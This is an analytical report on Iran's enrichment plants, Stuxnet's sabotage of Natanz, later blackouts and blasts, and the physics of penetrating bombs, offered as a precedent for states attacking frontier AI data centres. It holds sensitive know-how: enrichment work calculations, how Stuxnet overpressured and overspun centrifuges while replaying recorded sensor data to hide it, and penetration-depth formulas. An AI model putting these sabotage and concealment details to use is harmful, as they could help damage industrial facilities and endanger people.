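# Iran's hardened enrichment sites and the 2025 strikes as a precedent for attacking AI facilities

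## What were Iran's enrichment plants, and why were they built underground?

Iran enriched uranium at two sites, Natanz and Fordow, and prepared and processed the material at a third, Isfahan. Enriching uranium raises its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Power stations and bombs both need enriched uranium, at different levels, so other governments could never be sure which Iran was working towards. Iran maintained that its aims were peaceful. Over some twenty years it put most of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in underground halls. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed all three sites. The strikes have since become part of a debate over whether states could or should attack the large data centres that artificial intelligence (AI) depends on.

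### How enrichment works

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Power reactors mostly run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons use about 90 percent. To separate the isotopes, engineers turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into a centrifuge. Inside the centrifuge's casing, a cylinder called the rotor turns 50,000 to 100,000 times a minute, according to Georgia Tech. The spin pushes the heavier molecules towards the wall and leaves the gas near the axis a little richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so operators pipe machines together into a cascade, in which each stage passes its richer gas on to the next. Iran's full cascades mostly held 164 or 174 machines.

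Engineers measure the effort of enriching uranium in separative work units (SWU). Iran Watch, a group that tracks Iranian weapons programmes, uses the unit to grade centrifuges in *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*. *Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* lists 1 to 3 SWU a year for the P-1, the Pakistani design from which Iran derived its first model, the IR-1. The European TC-12 produces 40 SWU a year.

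The unit comes from a formula. Suppose an operator splits F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, and write x for the fraction of uranium-235 in each. The separative work is then

SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln[x/(1 − x)].

With waste at 0.3 percent, making a kilogram of 90 percent uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 SWU. The formula also explains why governments worry about modest enrichment levels, since most of the work goes into removing the first mass of uranium-238. For each kilogram of uranium-235 in the product, reaching 5 percent takes about 67 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent, reaching 20 percent takes 89 percent, and reaching 60 percent takes more than 97 percent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* similarly states that a bomb programme starting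 from stockpiled reactor fuel saves over 65 percent of the time. It also notes that civilian and military plants differ only in how the operators pipe the machines together.

Centrifuge plants are also small. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, compared them with the wartime American plant at Oak Ridge, which used an older method, employed 12,000 people at its peak and enclosed 44 acres under one roof. A centrifuge plant able to make one bomb's worth of uranium a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and in 2014 it would have cost perhaps $20 million. The study of electromagnetic emissions estimates that a plant of 1,000 machines needs about 500 square metres and 200 kilowatts, which makes it very hard to find in satellite images. Iran Watch estimates that 3,000 centrifuges need about 32,000 square feet (3,000 square metres)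 of floor space, the size of a large supermarket, and miners can cut a space that large into a mountain.

### The three sites before June 2025

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-linked body that checks declared nuclear material and sites, visited the enrichment plants at the end of May 2025. The cascade counts and production figures below come from the agency's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

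| Plant | Full cascades installed | Cascades operating | Highest enrichment | 60 percent gas made, 8 February to 16 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, main plant | 101 | 82 | 5 percent | none |
| Natanz, pilot plant | 8 | 7 | 60 percent | 19.2 kg |
| Fordow | 16 | 13 | 60 percent | 166.6 kg |

The IAEA counted over 20,000 machines in the 125 installed cascades. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025) puts the total at almost 22,000. Both figures are consistent with 125 cascades of 174 machines, which come to 21,750.

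**Natanz**, about 225 kilometres south of Tehran, did most of Iran's enrichment. Iran covertly moved its centrifuge research there in 2002, and an opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, exposed the site that August. According to *Natanz Enrichment Complex*, a profile by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the designers planned two underground buildings for 50,000 centrifuges, but Iran never came near that number. In 2025 one hall still lacked its planned centrifuges, and the other held over 18,400, according to Albright and Faragasso's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes*. The pilot plant had about 700 more above ground, where Iran tested new models and made small amounts of 60 percent enriched uranium. It had also expanded into part of an underground hall.

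The overburden (the soil, rock or concrete above the halls) at Natanz was thin. *Iran's Natanz Tunnel Complex* (Albright, Burkhard and Hannah, 2022) puts it at eight metres. blue News, a Swiss outlet, reported that it was "said to be" 40 to 50 metres. The lower figure is far more trustworthy because it comes from analysts who have followed the site for years, and other specialists also use it. Iran was meanwhile digging a new complex into a mountain just south of the plant, with halls deeper than Fordow's. It had announced the complex as the replacement for a surface centrifuge-assembly workshop that an explosion destroyed in July 2020.

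**Fordow** lies inside a mountain about 20 kilometres north of the city of Qom. It was designed to be small, with two halls of eight cascades each and room for some 3,000 centrifuges. Iran disclosed the plant to the IAEA in a letter of 21 September 2009, four days before the leaders of the United States, France and Britain revealed it publicly. Iran stopped enriching there under the nuclear agreement of 2015. The United States left that agreement in 2018, Iran dropped its commitments in steps from 2019, and by 2025 Fordow had become the main source of Iran's most highly enriched uranium. Between February and May 2025, it produced nine tenths of Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium with about one in eight of the country's centrifuges. In 2023 inspectors found particles enriched to 83.7 percent there, as King's College London's *Can Israel destroy Tehran's nuclear programme?* notes.

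Most estimates put Fordow 80 to 100 metres underground. *Operation Rising Lion*, from the British defence institute RUSI, gives roughly 80 to 90. Dolzikova and Bronk, in *The Challenges Involved in Military Strikes Against Iran's Nuclear Programme*, also for RUSI, allow up to 100 and caution that the exact depths are not public. A much larger figure, half a mile, comes from a remark by Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, to the Financial Times, reported in Iran International's *Iran's sensitive nuclear sites buried half a mile underground, Grossi says* (2025). Grossi has been inside Fordow, but he was speaking loosely and named no site, and he also described a spiral tunnel leading down. The half-mile may be the length of that tunnel rather than the depth of rock overhead.

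**Isfahan** had no enrichment plant in operation. Workers there converted yellowcake, a powder made from uranium ore, into the gas that centrifuges need, and a separate line could turn enriched gas into metal, the form a bomb requires. *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes both steps. The conversion buildings were above ground. Iran dug a tunnel complex north of them in about 2005 and originally declared it to the IAEA as a place to protect sensitive materials and equipment in case of attack. No reliable figure for the tunnels' depth is public.

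Isfahan was also important for storage. In August 2023 one above-ground fuel plant there held 83 percent of Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium, according to Albright and Faragasso. The stock had been growing quickly, and the IAEA estimated in the September 2025 issue of *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* that it had reached 440.9 kilograms by 13 June 2025. On 12 June, the day before the first Israeli strikes, Iran told the agency that it intended to set up another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to examine it the next day but never got there.

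### Why Iran dug

Planners in the region had in mind the example of Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that Israeli aircraft destroyed in 1981 while it was still under construction. According to Fields, a scholar at the University of Southern California, Israel claimed to have set Iraq back by at least a decade, but later researchers have disputed this. Iraq had relied on one exposed building that depended on foreign suppliers. Dolzikova and Bronk call comparisons between Osirak and Iran's programme "highly misplaced" because Iran had its own expertise and many sites.

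Iran explained its motive in a letter of 28 October 2009, which the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) reproduces in part. By Iran's account, threats of military attack had led it to prepare "contingency centers" for various organisations. Because Natanz was among the threatened targets, the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran asked the Passive Defence Organization, which protects sites by means other than weapons, for one of these centres so that enrichment "shall not be suspended in the case of any military attack". Iran said it allocated Fordow for this purpose in the second half of 2007.

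In 2018 Israel seized a collection of Iranian documents on the Amad Plan, a weapons project of the early 2000s. Drawing on those documents, *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir*, by Albright, Pabian and Stricker, concludes that construction at Fordow began as early as 2002, as a secret plant to turn low-enriched uranium into enough weapon-grade material for one or two bombs a year. That estimate fits the output of 3,000 IR-1 centrifuges, which at about one separative work unit (SWU) each supply 3,000 SWU a year. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as a bomb's worth for safeguards purposes, and making that much at 90 percent enrichment takes roughly 1,800 to 2,500 SWU if the feed is already at 3 to 5 percent.

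Satellite images show construction at Fordow between 2002 and 2004, but they don't settle the site's original purpose, because Iran's letter describes it as an already prepared centre that changed hands in 2007. Documents and inspectors' observations are stronger evidence. On their first visit, in October 2009, inspectors found workers stripping all the cascade piping out of one hall. Several of them concluded that Iran was hiding a layout meant for weapon-grade uranium, although Albright and colleagues acknowledge that not everyone accepts this. Iran denies that it ever designed the plant for anything but low enrichment. Concealment and protection from bombing are compatible explanations for building underground, since a hall under a mountain is hard both to see and to bomb.

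Fordow's depth limited its size. It was designed for 3,000 centrifuges, compared with 50,000 at Natanz, which had a much thinner cover. Any extra space had to be cut out of the mountain, and in 2009 inspectors saw workers removing more rock to fit larger feed equipment. Since Iran could not easily enlarge Fordow, it increased the plant's output within the existing space. It installed IR-6 centrifuges, a far more productive model, in ten of the sixteen cascades. In December 2024 it also began feeding the two cascades that made 60 percent enriched uranium with gas enriched to 20 percent instead of 5 percent, which raised their output to over 34 kilograms of uranium a month.

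This worked because the last steps of enrichment need little separative work. The long first step stayed mostly at Natanz, where the main plant made 2,671 kilograms of gas enriched up to 5 percent between February and May 2025, compared with 229 kilograms at Fordow. Fordow was therefore a poor substitute for Natanz as a producer of reactor fuel, despite what the 2009 letter promised, but it was well suited to enriching Natanz's output further.

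### What each protection was meant to stop

Iran buried its enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow to protect them from bombs. Eight metres of cover at Natanz meant that an attacker would need penetrating bombs, and the rock at Fordow was meant to defeat all but the largest of those. But a plant cannot be entirely underground, because it needs power, cooling, air and a way in. When inspectors first toured Fordow, they listed a utilities building with electricity transformers and water chillers, and the tunnel entrances and a ventilation shaft were visible from above.

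Iran also had air defences, with Russian S-300 missiles for long range, its own Khordad 15 for medium range and the Russian Tor M-1 for short range. The longer-range systems threatened the aircraft. The Tor could also shoot down bombs on their way to the target, so an attacker would have to suppress the launchers first and then send several bombs for each aiming point. Dolzikova and Bronk, writing before the war, did not expect these defences to hold for long, because Israel had already beaten them in October 2024.

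Iran also spread the work over several cities so that one raid could not end the programme as the raid on Osirak had ended a reactor. The Council on Foreign Relations counts more than thirty nuclear facilities across the country. The Cipher Brief's *Why Iran's Nuclear Program Cannot Be Dismantled from the Air*, an opinion article from June 2025, describes this as a network designed to absorb a first strike and rebuild: "Knock out one node, and others remain." That is true of the buildings but only partly true of production. Conversion, enrichment and metal-making depend on one another, so losing one step interrupts production unless there is a duplicate plant or a stock large enough to cover the gap. Iran had a second enrichment plant and a large stock of enriched gas, but its main conversion plant, at Isfahan, was above ground.

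Secrecy was the cheapest protection for Iran's enrichment plants, but it was the first to fail, when Natanz was exposed in 2002 and Fordow in 2009. Raas and Long (2007) argued in *Osirak Redux?* that precision weapons could already reach deeply buried targets, which left an attacker limited mainly by knowledge of where the sites were. After both sites were exposed, Iran could still hide the movement of equipment and material. From February 2021 it barred the IAEA from monitoring centrifuge manufacture, so by 2025 no outsider could tell how many machines Iran had made beyond those the inspectors saw installed.

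### Why people who study AI look at these sites

Advanced AI also depends on a few expensive places. Its basic input is compute, the chips and machine time used to train and run AI systems. A training run is a computation, spread over thousands of chips for weeks or months, that produces model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The largest runs take place in frontier data centres, the few biggest sites for training or running leading models, each of which draws hundreds of megawatts or more. Some strategists have proposed that states deter one another from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage such projects, an idea they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Iran is the best-documented case of states attacking a hardened, closely watched technical programme. The analogy is imperfect in two ways. A frontier data centre uses at least a thousand times the power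 of the 200-kilowatt centrifuge plant, which would be hard to find from space. And Iran could move its enriched uranium only by road in heavy cylinders, whereas a developer can copy model weights like any other file.

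## How did Stuxnet damage Natanz, and how long did the damage last?

Stuxnet was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another, written to break centrifuges at Natanz while the plant seemed to be running normally. VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian anti-virus company, discovered it in 2010. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, and in 2012 American officials described the operation to David Sanger of the New York Times. The worm arrived on laptops and memory sticks, so the plant's eight metres of cover and ring of air defences did not protect it.

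### How the worm got in

The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, so somebody had to carry the worm inside. Langner (2013), a German specialist in industrial control systems, analyzed the code himself and described two very different versions in *To Kill a Centrifuge*. He concluded that the early version could not spread far by itself, so somebody had to install it by hand or give an engineer a memory stick with an infected project file on it. The later version, from 2009, could copy itself across trusted networks and onto memory sticks. Langner infers that by then the attackers had lost their direct way in.

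In both cases the attackers avoided the plant's own defences and targeted its contractors. These firms did specialised engineering work and were much less careful about security than Natanz. Their staff were allowed to plug equipment into the plant's most sensitive systems, and they unknowingly carried the worm inside. Each copy of the later version also recorded the computers it had infected, which allowed researchers to trace the spread backwards. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), a study for the security firm Symantec, used these records to identify five industrial facilities in Iran that the attackers had tried to infect, in three waves over ten months from June 2009.

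A human agent may also have helped. Cluley's *Stuxnet* cites a Dutch press report that someone working for the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, played a key part. The claim depends on that report alone, though it fits Langner's view that the early version needed a person with physical access. Before Stuxnet, a foreign intelligence service had reportedly sabotaged Turkish-made power equipment supplied to the Natanz pilot plant, causing limited damage.

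The later version copied itself, which made it far easier to notice, and it ended up on roughly 100,000 computers worldwide. Langner argues that it spread because contractors took their infected laptops to other clients, whose networks connected to others in turn, and not because of a programming mistake, as is popularly believed. The attackers also could not switch the worm off inside infected controllers. In August 2010 Iran's national telecommunications provider cut the link to the servers the attackers had used to monitor the worm, and after that it ran unattended.

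### How it broke the centrifuges

A centrifuge's weak point is its rotor, which spins close to the limit of what its material can bear. Iran's IR-1 rotors were especially unreliable, and Iran coped by making new machines faster than the old ones broke. It also built a protection system that closed valves around any centrifuge that began to vibrate, so the rest of the cascade could keep running. If too many machines in one stage were isolated, gas pressure there rose and a relief valve released the excess gas. Control-room screens marked each isolated machine with a grey dot. Operators had seen grey dots since the plant opened, so a few more would not have alarmed them.

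The early version of Stuxnet attacked this protection system. According to McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues' *Stuxnet 0.5*, this version was in circulation by November 2007 and in development as early as November 2005. It closed valves so that gas flowed into a cascade but could not get out, and it kept the relief valves shut. As pressure rose, more gas pressed against the spinning rotors. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) finds that the attack targeted six of the 18 cascades in a module, the block in which Iran installed its centrifuges, and isolated 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each targeted cascade.

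To hide the attack, the program recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them back in a loop to both the operators and the automatic alarms for as long as the attack lasted. Langner believes the program was also meant to stop before the gas turned solid, because solidifying gas would have wrecked hundreds of machines at once and led Iranian engineers to the cause. Wearing the rotors out early was safer for the attackers. Nobody outside the operation has been able to separate the effect of this version from the ordinary breakage of those years.

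The 2009 version changed the speed of the rotors instead. An IR-1 normally turned at about 63,000 revolutions a minute. Stuxnet commanded a speed of 84,600 for 15 minutes, waited about 27 days, then slowed the rotor almost to a standstill over 50 minutes and brought it back to speed. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, calculated that the higher speed would take the rotor wall from 334 to 443 metres a second. The aluminium tube fails at about 440 to 450. Stress in the wall rises with the square of the speed, so the increase would have raised it by about three quarters. Slowing down is also dangerous, because on the way down and back up a rotor passes through speeds at which it vibrates strongly and can break.

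The centrifuges may never have reached the speeds that the worm commanded. Albright and colleagues note that the 15-minute attack may have ended before the motors reached full speed, and that the rotors may have lost less than a fifth of their speed in 50 minutes. Symantec's researchers told them that the worm contained no code to stop the plant's safety systems from emptying gas out of a failing cascade.

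According to Langner, only the pressure attack replayed recorded readings. Many accounts say the 2009 version did too, a belief he had helped to spread. The speed attack instead suspended the plant's own control program, which left the last normal speed in the controller's memory. Since rotor speed hardly ever changes, the frozen number looked right. This disguise was cruder, and Langner thinks staff could have heard a whole cascade slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection.

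### What the inspectors recorded

Iran never published its losses, so the best evidence comes from IAEA inspectors, who reported every few months how many cascades were working. Albright and colleagues found in those reports that the problems were concentrated in module A26, a group of 18 cascades.

| IAEA report | Cascades enriching | Under vacuum, not enriching | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
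| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| February 2010 | 6 | at most 1 | 11 |

The 11 disconnected cascades contained 1,804 centrifuges, not all of which were necessarily broken. Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 IR-1s in late 2009 or early 2010, equivalent to six cascades and a little over a tenth of the 8,692 machines installed at the November 2009 peak. Zetter (2011), a journalist who reconstructed the worm's discovery, reports estimates of 1,000 to 2,000 over a few months, made after inspectors reviewed footage from cameras outside the cascade rooms.

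Some of these machines would have failed anyway. Officials close to the IAEA put normal breakage at up to 10 percent a year, or about 220 machines in three months at a plant of that size. On those figures, a loss of 1,000 in one winter would be nearly 800 more than normal.

The evidence that Stuxnet caused the excess is strong but circumstantial. The code contains the IR-1's normal operating frequency, 1,064 cycles a second, which few outsiders knew, and the highest speed it sets is almost exactly the speed at which an IR-1 rotor fails. The dates also fit, as Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said in November 2010 that a virus had been sent to the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago". President Ahmadinejad admitted that software had created problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges".

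However, Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the two makes of motor power supply that the worm looked for. A batch of badly made centrifuges could also have failed together, although that would not explain why they ran for so long first. The number of cascades enriching in A26 had already begun to fall by August 2009, only two months after the first copies of the new version were released, and those copies might not yet have reached the plant. Langner points out that nobody knows how many controllers at Natanz the worm infected. Stuxnet probably broke most of the extra machines, but the figure of 1,000 is the number Iran replaced that winter, including some that failed for other reasons.

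### How long was the setback?

A setback is the estimated extra time a programme needs to reach a goal because of an attack. Estimates for Stuxnet range from nothing to five years or more. Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, suggested five years or more. American officials estimated eighteen months to two years, according to *Stuxnet*, an article in the student publication Inquiries Journal. Langner estimated two years. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, a Belfer Center policy brief by Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University, puts the setback at less than three months.

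*Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) disputes that Stuxnet caused any setback. Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, relied on the IAEA's physical inventories, which she considers the most credible public data on the programme. She found that the plant's performance improved year on year, including the period when Stuxnet was supposedly damaging it, and concluded that "it is evident that there was no setback during that period" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*).

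The output figures support her. Production of low-enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, while the machines were failing, and held steady for months afterwards. Jones (2011), in *What Cyber Attack?*, found the same steady rate in the IAEA's February 2011 report. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, notes that the stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013.

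Rising output does not prove that nothing was lost, though, since the plant might have grown faster without the worm, as Barzashka concedes. There are signs of such a loss. In 2010 Iran needed more gas for each kilogram of product, so its centrifuges were working less efficiently. Six cascades in module A26 were still down that August, and in mid-November the whole plant briefly stopped enriching. In a February 2011 update quoted by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Albright and his co-authors judged that the attack had slowed the plant's expansion in 2010 but "did not stop it or even delay the continued buildup" of low-enriched uranium. By the end of 2011, Albright and Stricker considered Iran "largely recovered", according to their *Iran's Nuclear Program in 2011*.

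Much of the disagreement therefore comes from measuring the damage against different goals. The setback was close to zero if measured by the stock of enriched uranium, but probably some months, and perhaps most of a year, if measured by the number of machines Iran wanted to have running. A rough calculation also gives a setback of months. If 1,000 centrifuges had stood idle for a full year, the lost work would have equalled three months' output from the 4,000 or so that Langner counts as operating in mid-2010.

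Langner's two-year estimate is much harder to defend. He argued that even destroying every operating centrifuge at once would have set Iran back no more than two years, because it had another 5,000 in stock and could make the IR-1 on an industrial scale. If so, losing a tenth of the installed machines should have caused a much shorter delay. His estimate also depends on the claim that months of unexplained failures undermined the engineers' confidence and kept them looking for faults that did not exist. This is plausible, and Salehi would be unlikely to have admitted it, but no one has measured the effect.

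Barzashka goes further and argues that Stuxnet was of "net benefit" to Iran because it made the Iranians more careful and persuaded the rest of the world that the programme was in trouble while Iran quietly carried on. The argument about caution is convincing, but the claim that other countries became complacent is less so, since the United States and the European Union imposed their harshest oil sanctions on Iran in 2012, well after the worm became public.

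### Was the attack worth its cost?

Lindsay, a political scientist, judged in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that Stuxnet produced at best "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself". He argued that weapons that do precise physical damage are so complicated to build that they favour strong states over weak ones and leave defenders with better chances than people tend to assume. Stuxnet's fame had encouraged the opposite belief, that cyber attack is cheap and defence hopeless. He also found that such attacks are most attractive where deterrence already holds, that is, where neither side wants open war.

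In *Author's Response to Article Review 83*, Slayton (2017) estimates that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars on Stuxnet and Iran only tens of millions on dealing with it. Breaking into a computer can be cheap, but learning how to make a centrifuge plant fail quietly is expensive, because much of that knowledge is in engineers' heads and an attacker has to get it through spies. Langner concludes that the attackers must also have tested the worm on a working IR-1 cascade filled with real uranium gas, since empty centrifuges behave differently.

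Slayton stresses that these are order-of-magnitude estimates, and a Dutch report relayed by Cluley puts the attackers' cost at a billion dollars. Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objects that Stuxnet is probably an outlier and a poor basis for general conclusions. Slayton answered that people study unusual cases, such as the Cuban missile crisis, because they are influential. Valeriano's objection has less force for the narrower purpose of judging sabotage against a guarded industrial site, where Stuxnet is a natural case to use.

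Cost may not have been the deciding factor anyway. Slayton estimates that both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year, far more than either spent on the worm. Washington also wanted to prevent an Israeli bombing raid on Natanz. If Stuxnet helped to postpone one, the attackers gained a benefit that the number of broken centrifuges doesn't measure.

### The explosion of 2020 and the blackout of 2021

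Iran recovered from Stuxnet by replacing the lost centrifuges. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), which summarises a Washington Post account, describes hundreds of new machines arriving even though sanctions barred Iran from buying nuclear equipment abroad. On 2 July 2020 an explosion wrecked the hall at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges, which reduced its ability to replace machines. Iranian officials called it sabotage. The hall was above ground, so burying the cascades had not protected it. Iran responded by building a deep complex in the neighbouring mountain, which analysts call Pickaxe Mountain.

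On 11 April 2021 the underground plant at Natanz lost its electricity. Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*, drawing on Albright, explains that operators have to slow centrifuge rotors gradually. If the main and backup power fail together, the machines slow down uncontrolled, vibrate, and sometimes fly apart, while the gas inside them turns solid. Restoring the power is easier than repairing this damage. The blackout caused functional damage, meaning damage that stops a facility working without destroying its structure, and it probably ruined equipment as well.

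It is uncertain how much equipment the blast affected. JNS's *Natanz blast likely took 5,000 centrifuges offline, though its progression is troublesome* reports an early assessment by JINSA, a Washington think tank, that the blast stopped about half of the machines then enriching. JINSA thought the advanced models in the second hall had escaped. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran’s Advanced Centrifuges* (2021), written months later with more inspection data, finds that the blast affected half of the IR-2m cascades as well as half of the IR-1s. The later account is more reliable, but it says only that many of the centrifuges "could have been destroyed", because the IAEA was counting installed cascades and their number did not change.

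Iran again replaced the broken machines, most likely within months. Two days after the blackout it announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, which it had never done before. By October 2022 Iran had started a third underground cascade of IR-6 centrifuges at Natanz and had finished installing seven more cascades of other advanced models in about six weeks, according to an IAEA document (Taipei Times, 2022). By June 2025 the underground plant held about twice as many centrifuges as at its peak before the Stuxnet losses, and many of them were much more productive than the IR-1.

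Sabotage did not cause all of this growth. Iran had been adding advanced cascades at Natanz since November 2020 and announced a new set of 164 IR-6 machines the day before the blackout. The timing of the move to 60 percent makes it easier to read as retaliation. None of the attacks left Iran with a smaller enrichment capacity two years later.

### What burial did not protect

Saboteurs reached Natanz through contractors' laptops, a surface workshop and the electricity supply. The underground halls depended on all three, so the roof over the cascades did not protect them from any of these attacks. Iran could reduce some of these weaknesses by moving its assembly work, and in principle generators, into a mountain, but it could not run the plant without outside suppliers, software and people who came and went. The power supply was still a weakness in June 2025, when Israel cut it again.

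Stuxnet's damage to Natanz was temporary partly because the attack had to stay covert. To make engineers blame their own machines, an attacker can break only about as many as might plausibly fail without sabotage. The plant's high failure rate helped hide the damage, but it also limited how much Stuxnet could do before someone investigated. The same constraint would apply to proposals for covertly sabotaging AI training. The 2021 blackout, which everyone noticed at once, probably did more damage in a day than Stuxnet did in a winter.

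The other reason was that Iran made its own centrifuges and kept thousands in reserve. A country that had to import them might have needed years to recover from the same losses. To do lasting harm to Iran, an attacker would have had to destroy most of the installed machines and the means of making more. Destroying the machines at Fordow meant getting a bomb through the mountain.

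## How deep can a conventional bomb reach?

The heaviest conventional penetrating bomb, the American GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator, probably goes roughly ten metres into strong rock, and its explosion breaks rock for a few metres beyond that. Fordow's halls are probably 80 to 100 metres down. News reports often give the bomb's reach as about 60 metres, but that figure applies to earth, which is far easier to penetrate than rock.

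### How a penetrating bomb works

When a bomb explodes on the surface, the ground reflects most of the blast because air is about a thousand times less dense than soil. Gsponer estimates in *The B61-based "Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator"* that at most 10 percent of the energy of a chemical explosion near the surface enters the ground. Nearly all of the energy enters the ground if the bomb explodes a few metres down.

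To get the explosive that far, engineers put it in a thick, narrow steel case with a pointed nose, which concentrates the bomb's weight on a small area. The aircraft releases the bomb from high altitude so that it lands fast. Without air resistance, a fall from 12,500 metres would bring it to about 500 metres a second. The fuse then has to wait until the bomb is deep enough. A bomb that hits at that speed and travels eight metres into the ground stops in about three hundredths of a second, and everything inside it must survive an average deceleration of about 1,600 times gravity. Crews can set the GBU-57's fuse to fire at a chosen depth, according to GlyphSignal's *GBU 57A/B MOP*, a copy of an encyclopaedia entry.

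The explosion sends a shock wave through the rock that can collapse a hall the bomb never entered. How far away the shock wave can do this depends on the amount of explosive, and the GBU-57 carries less than its size suggests.

### The GBU-57's published figures

After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American engineers found that their existing penetrators had not gone deep enough into bunkers and had done little damage, so they wanted a larger bomb, according to Scientific American. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator (MOP)* lists the resulting bomb as weighing 30,000 pounds (13,600 kilograms), including 5,740 pounds (2,600 kilograms) of explosive, and measuring 6.2 metres long and 0.8 metres in diameter. The War Zone's *Our Best Look Yet At The Massive Ordnance Penetrator Bunker Buster Bomb* reports slightly lower weights from the markings on a live bomb in photographs,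 at 27,125 pounds (12,300 kilograms) in all and 5,342 pounds (2,420 kilograms) of explosive. The markings are better evidence, but the Air Force has several versions of the bomb and the photographs do not show which one this is. By either set of figures, explosive makes up about a fifth of the bomb's weight.

That much explosive does not reach far through rock. Gsponer estimates that a shallow-buried nuclear explosion of one megaton (a million tonnes of TNT) destroys even the best-built tunnels within 150 to 250 metres. The range grows with the cube root of the energy, because the energy spreads through a volume. Scaling down to the GBU-57's load gives a range of two to four metres. This is a very long extrapolation, and a poorly built hall would fail at a greater distance, but it shows that the bomb has to stop close to its target.

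The bomb's claimed depth is less certain than its weight. InternetUA's *Ось такий він, «Пенетратор» для аятол* (2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on the BBC, gives about 61 metres underground without naming the material. Grey Dynamics' *GBU-57 Bunker Buster* gives 60 metres of earth or 18 metres of reinforced concrete, and cautions that geology changes both figures. Neither source gives a figure for hard rock. Lerner's *Why Last Year's Bunker-Buster Success May Not Be Repeated At Pickaxe* (2026) notes that the bomb's real performance in different kinds of rock is not public, so outsiders have to estimate it.

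### Newton's estimate

Isaac Newton supplied the simplest method in his *Principia* of 1687. A fast projectile stops once it has pushed aside a mass of ground equal to its own, because by then it has given up its momentum. For a cylinder this means

depth ≈ length × (density of the bomb ÷ density of the ground).

A cylinder 6.2 metres long and 0.8 metres wide has a volume of 3.1 cubic metres, so a 13,600-kilogram bomb of that size has an average density of about 4,360 kilograms per cubic metre. Rock has a density of about 2,600. The estimated depth is the bomb's length times the ratio of these densities, 6.2 × 4,360 ÷ 2,600, or 10.4 metres. The lower weight from the markings gives 9.4 metres.

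The estimate ignores the strength of the rock, which reduces the true depth. At 500 metres a second the bomb presses on the rock with about 325 megapascals, only about three times the strength of good rock, so breaking the rock takes up much of the bomb's momentum. The estimate also ignores the shape of the nose, which increases the true depth. Newton's argument assumes that the ground ahead of the projectile takes on its full speed, but a pointed nose pushes the ground aside more slowly and so loses less momentum. In good rock these two errors largely cancel. Clay has little strength, so the second error dominates there and the estimate of about 14 metres is far too low.

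### What the tests show

Engineers rely instead on formulas fitted to experiments. Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, began an earth-penetration programme in 1960. The National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005) counts more than 3,000 tests, in soil, rock, ice and concrete. Young (1997), in *Penetration Equations*, summarised the results for impacts above 61 metres a second as

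D = 0.000018 × S × N × (m/A)^0.7 × (V − 30.5).

D is the depth in metres, m the bomb's mass in kilograms, A its cross-sectional area in square metres and V its impact speed in metres a second. N describes the shape of its nose and is about 1 for a long, pointed one. S describes the ground and is higher for softer ground.

The GBU-57 has a mass of about 27,000 kilograms per square metre of cross-section. The table applies Young's equation to the bomb's published dimensions at two impact speeds, 500 and 305 metres a second. The bomb would reach the higher speed if it fell without air resistance. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the bombs dropped in June 2025 exceeded 1,000 feet (305 metres) a second, so the true speed was probably between the two.

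| Ground | S | Depth at 500 m/s | Depth at 305 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-strength rock | 0.76 | 8 m | 5 m |
| Concrete, typical | 0.9 | 10 m | 6 m |
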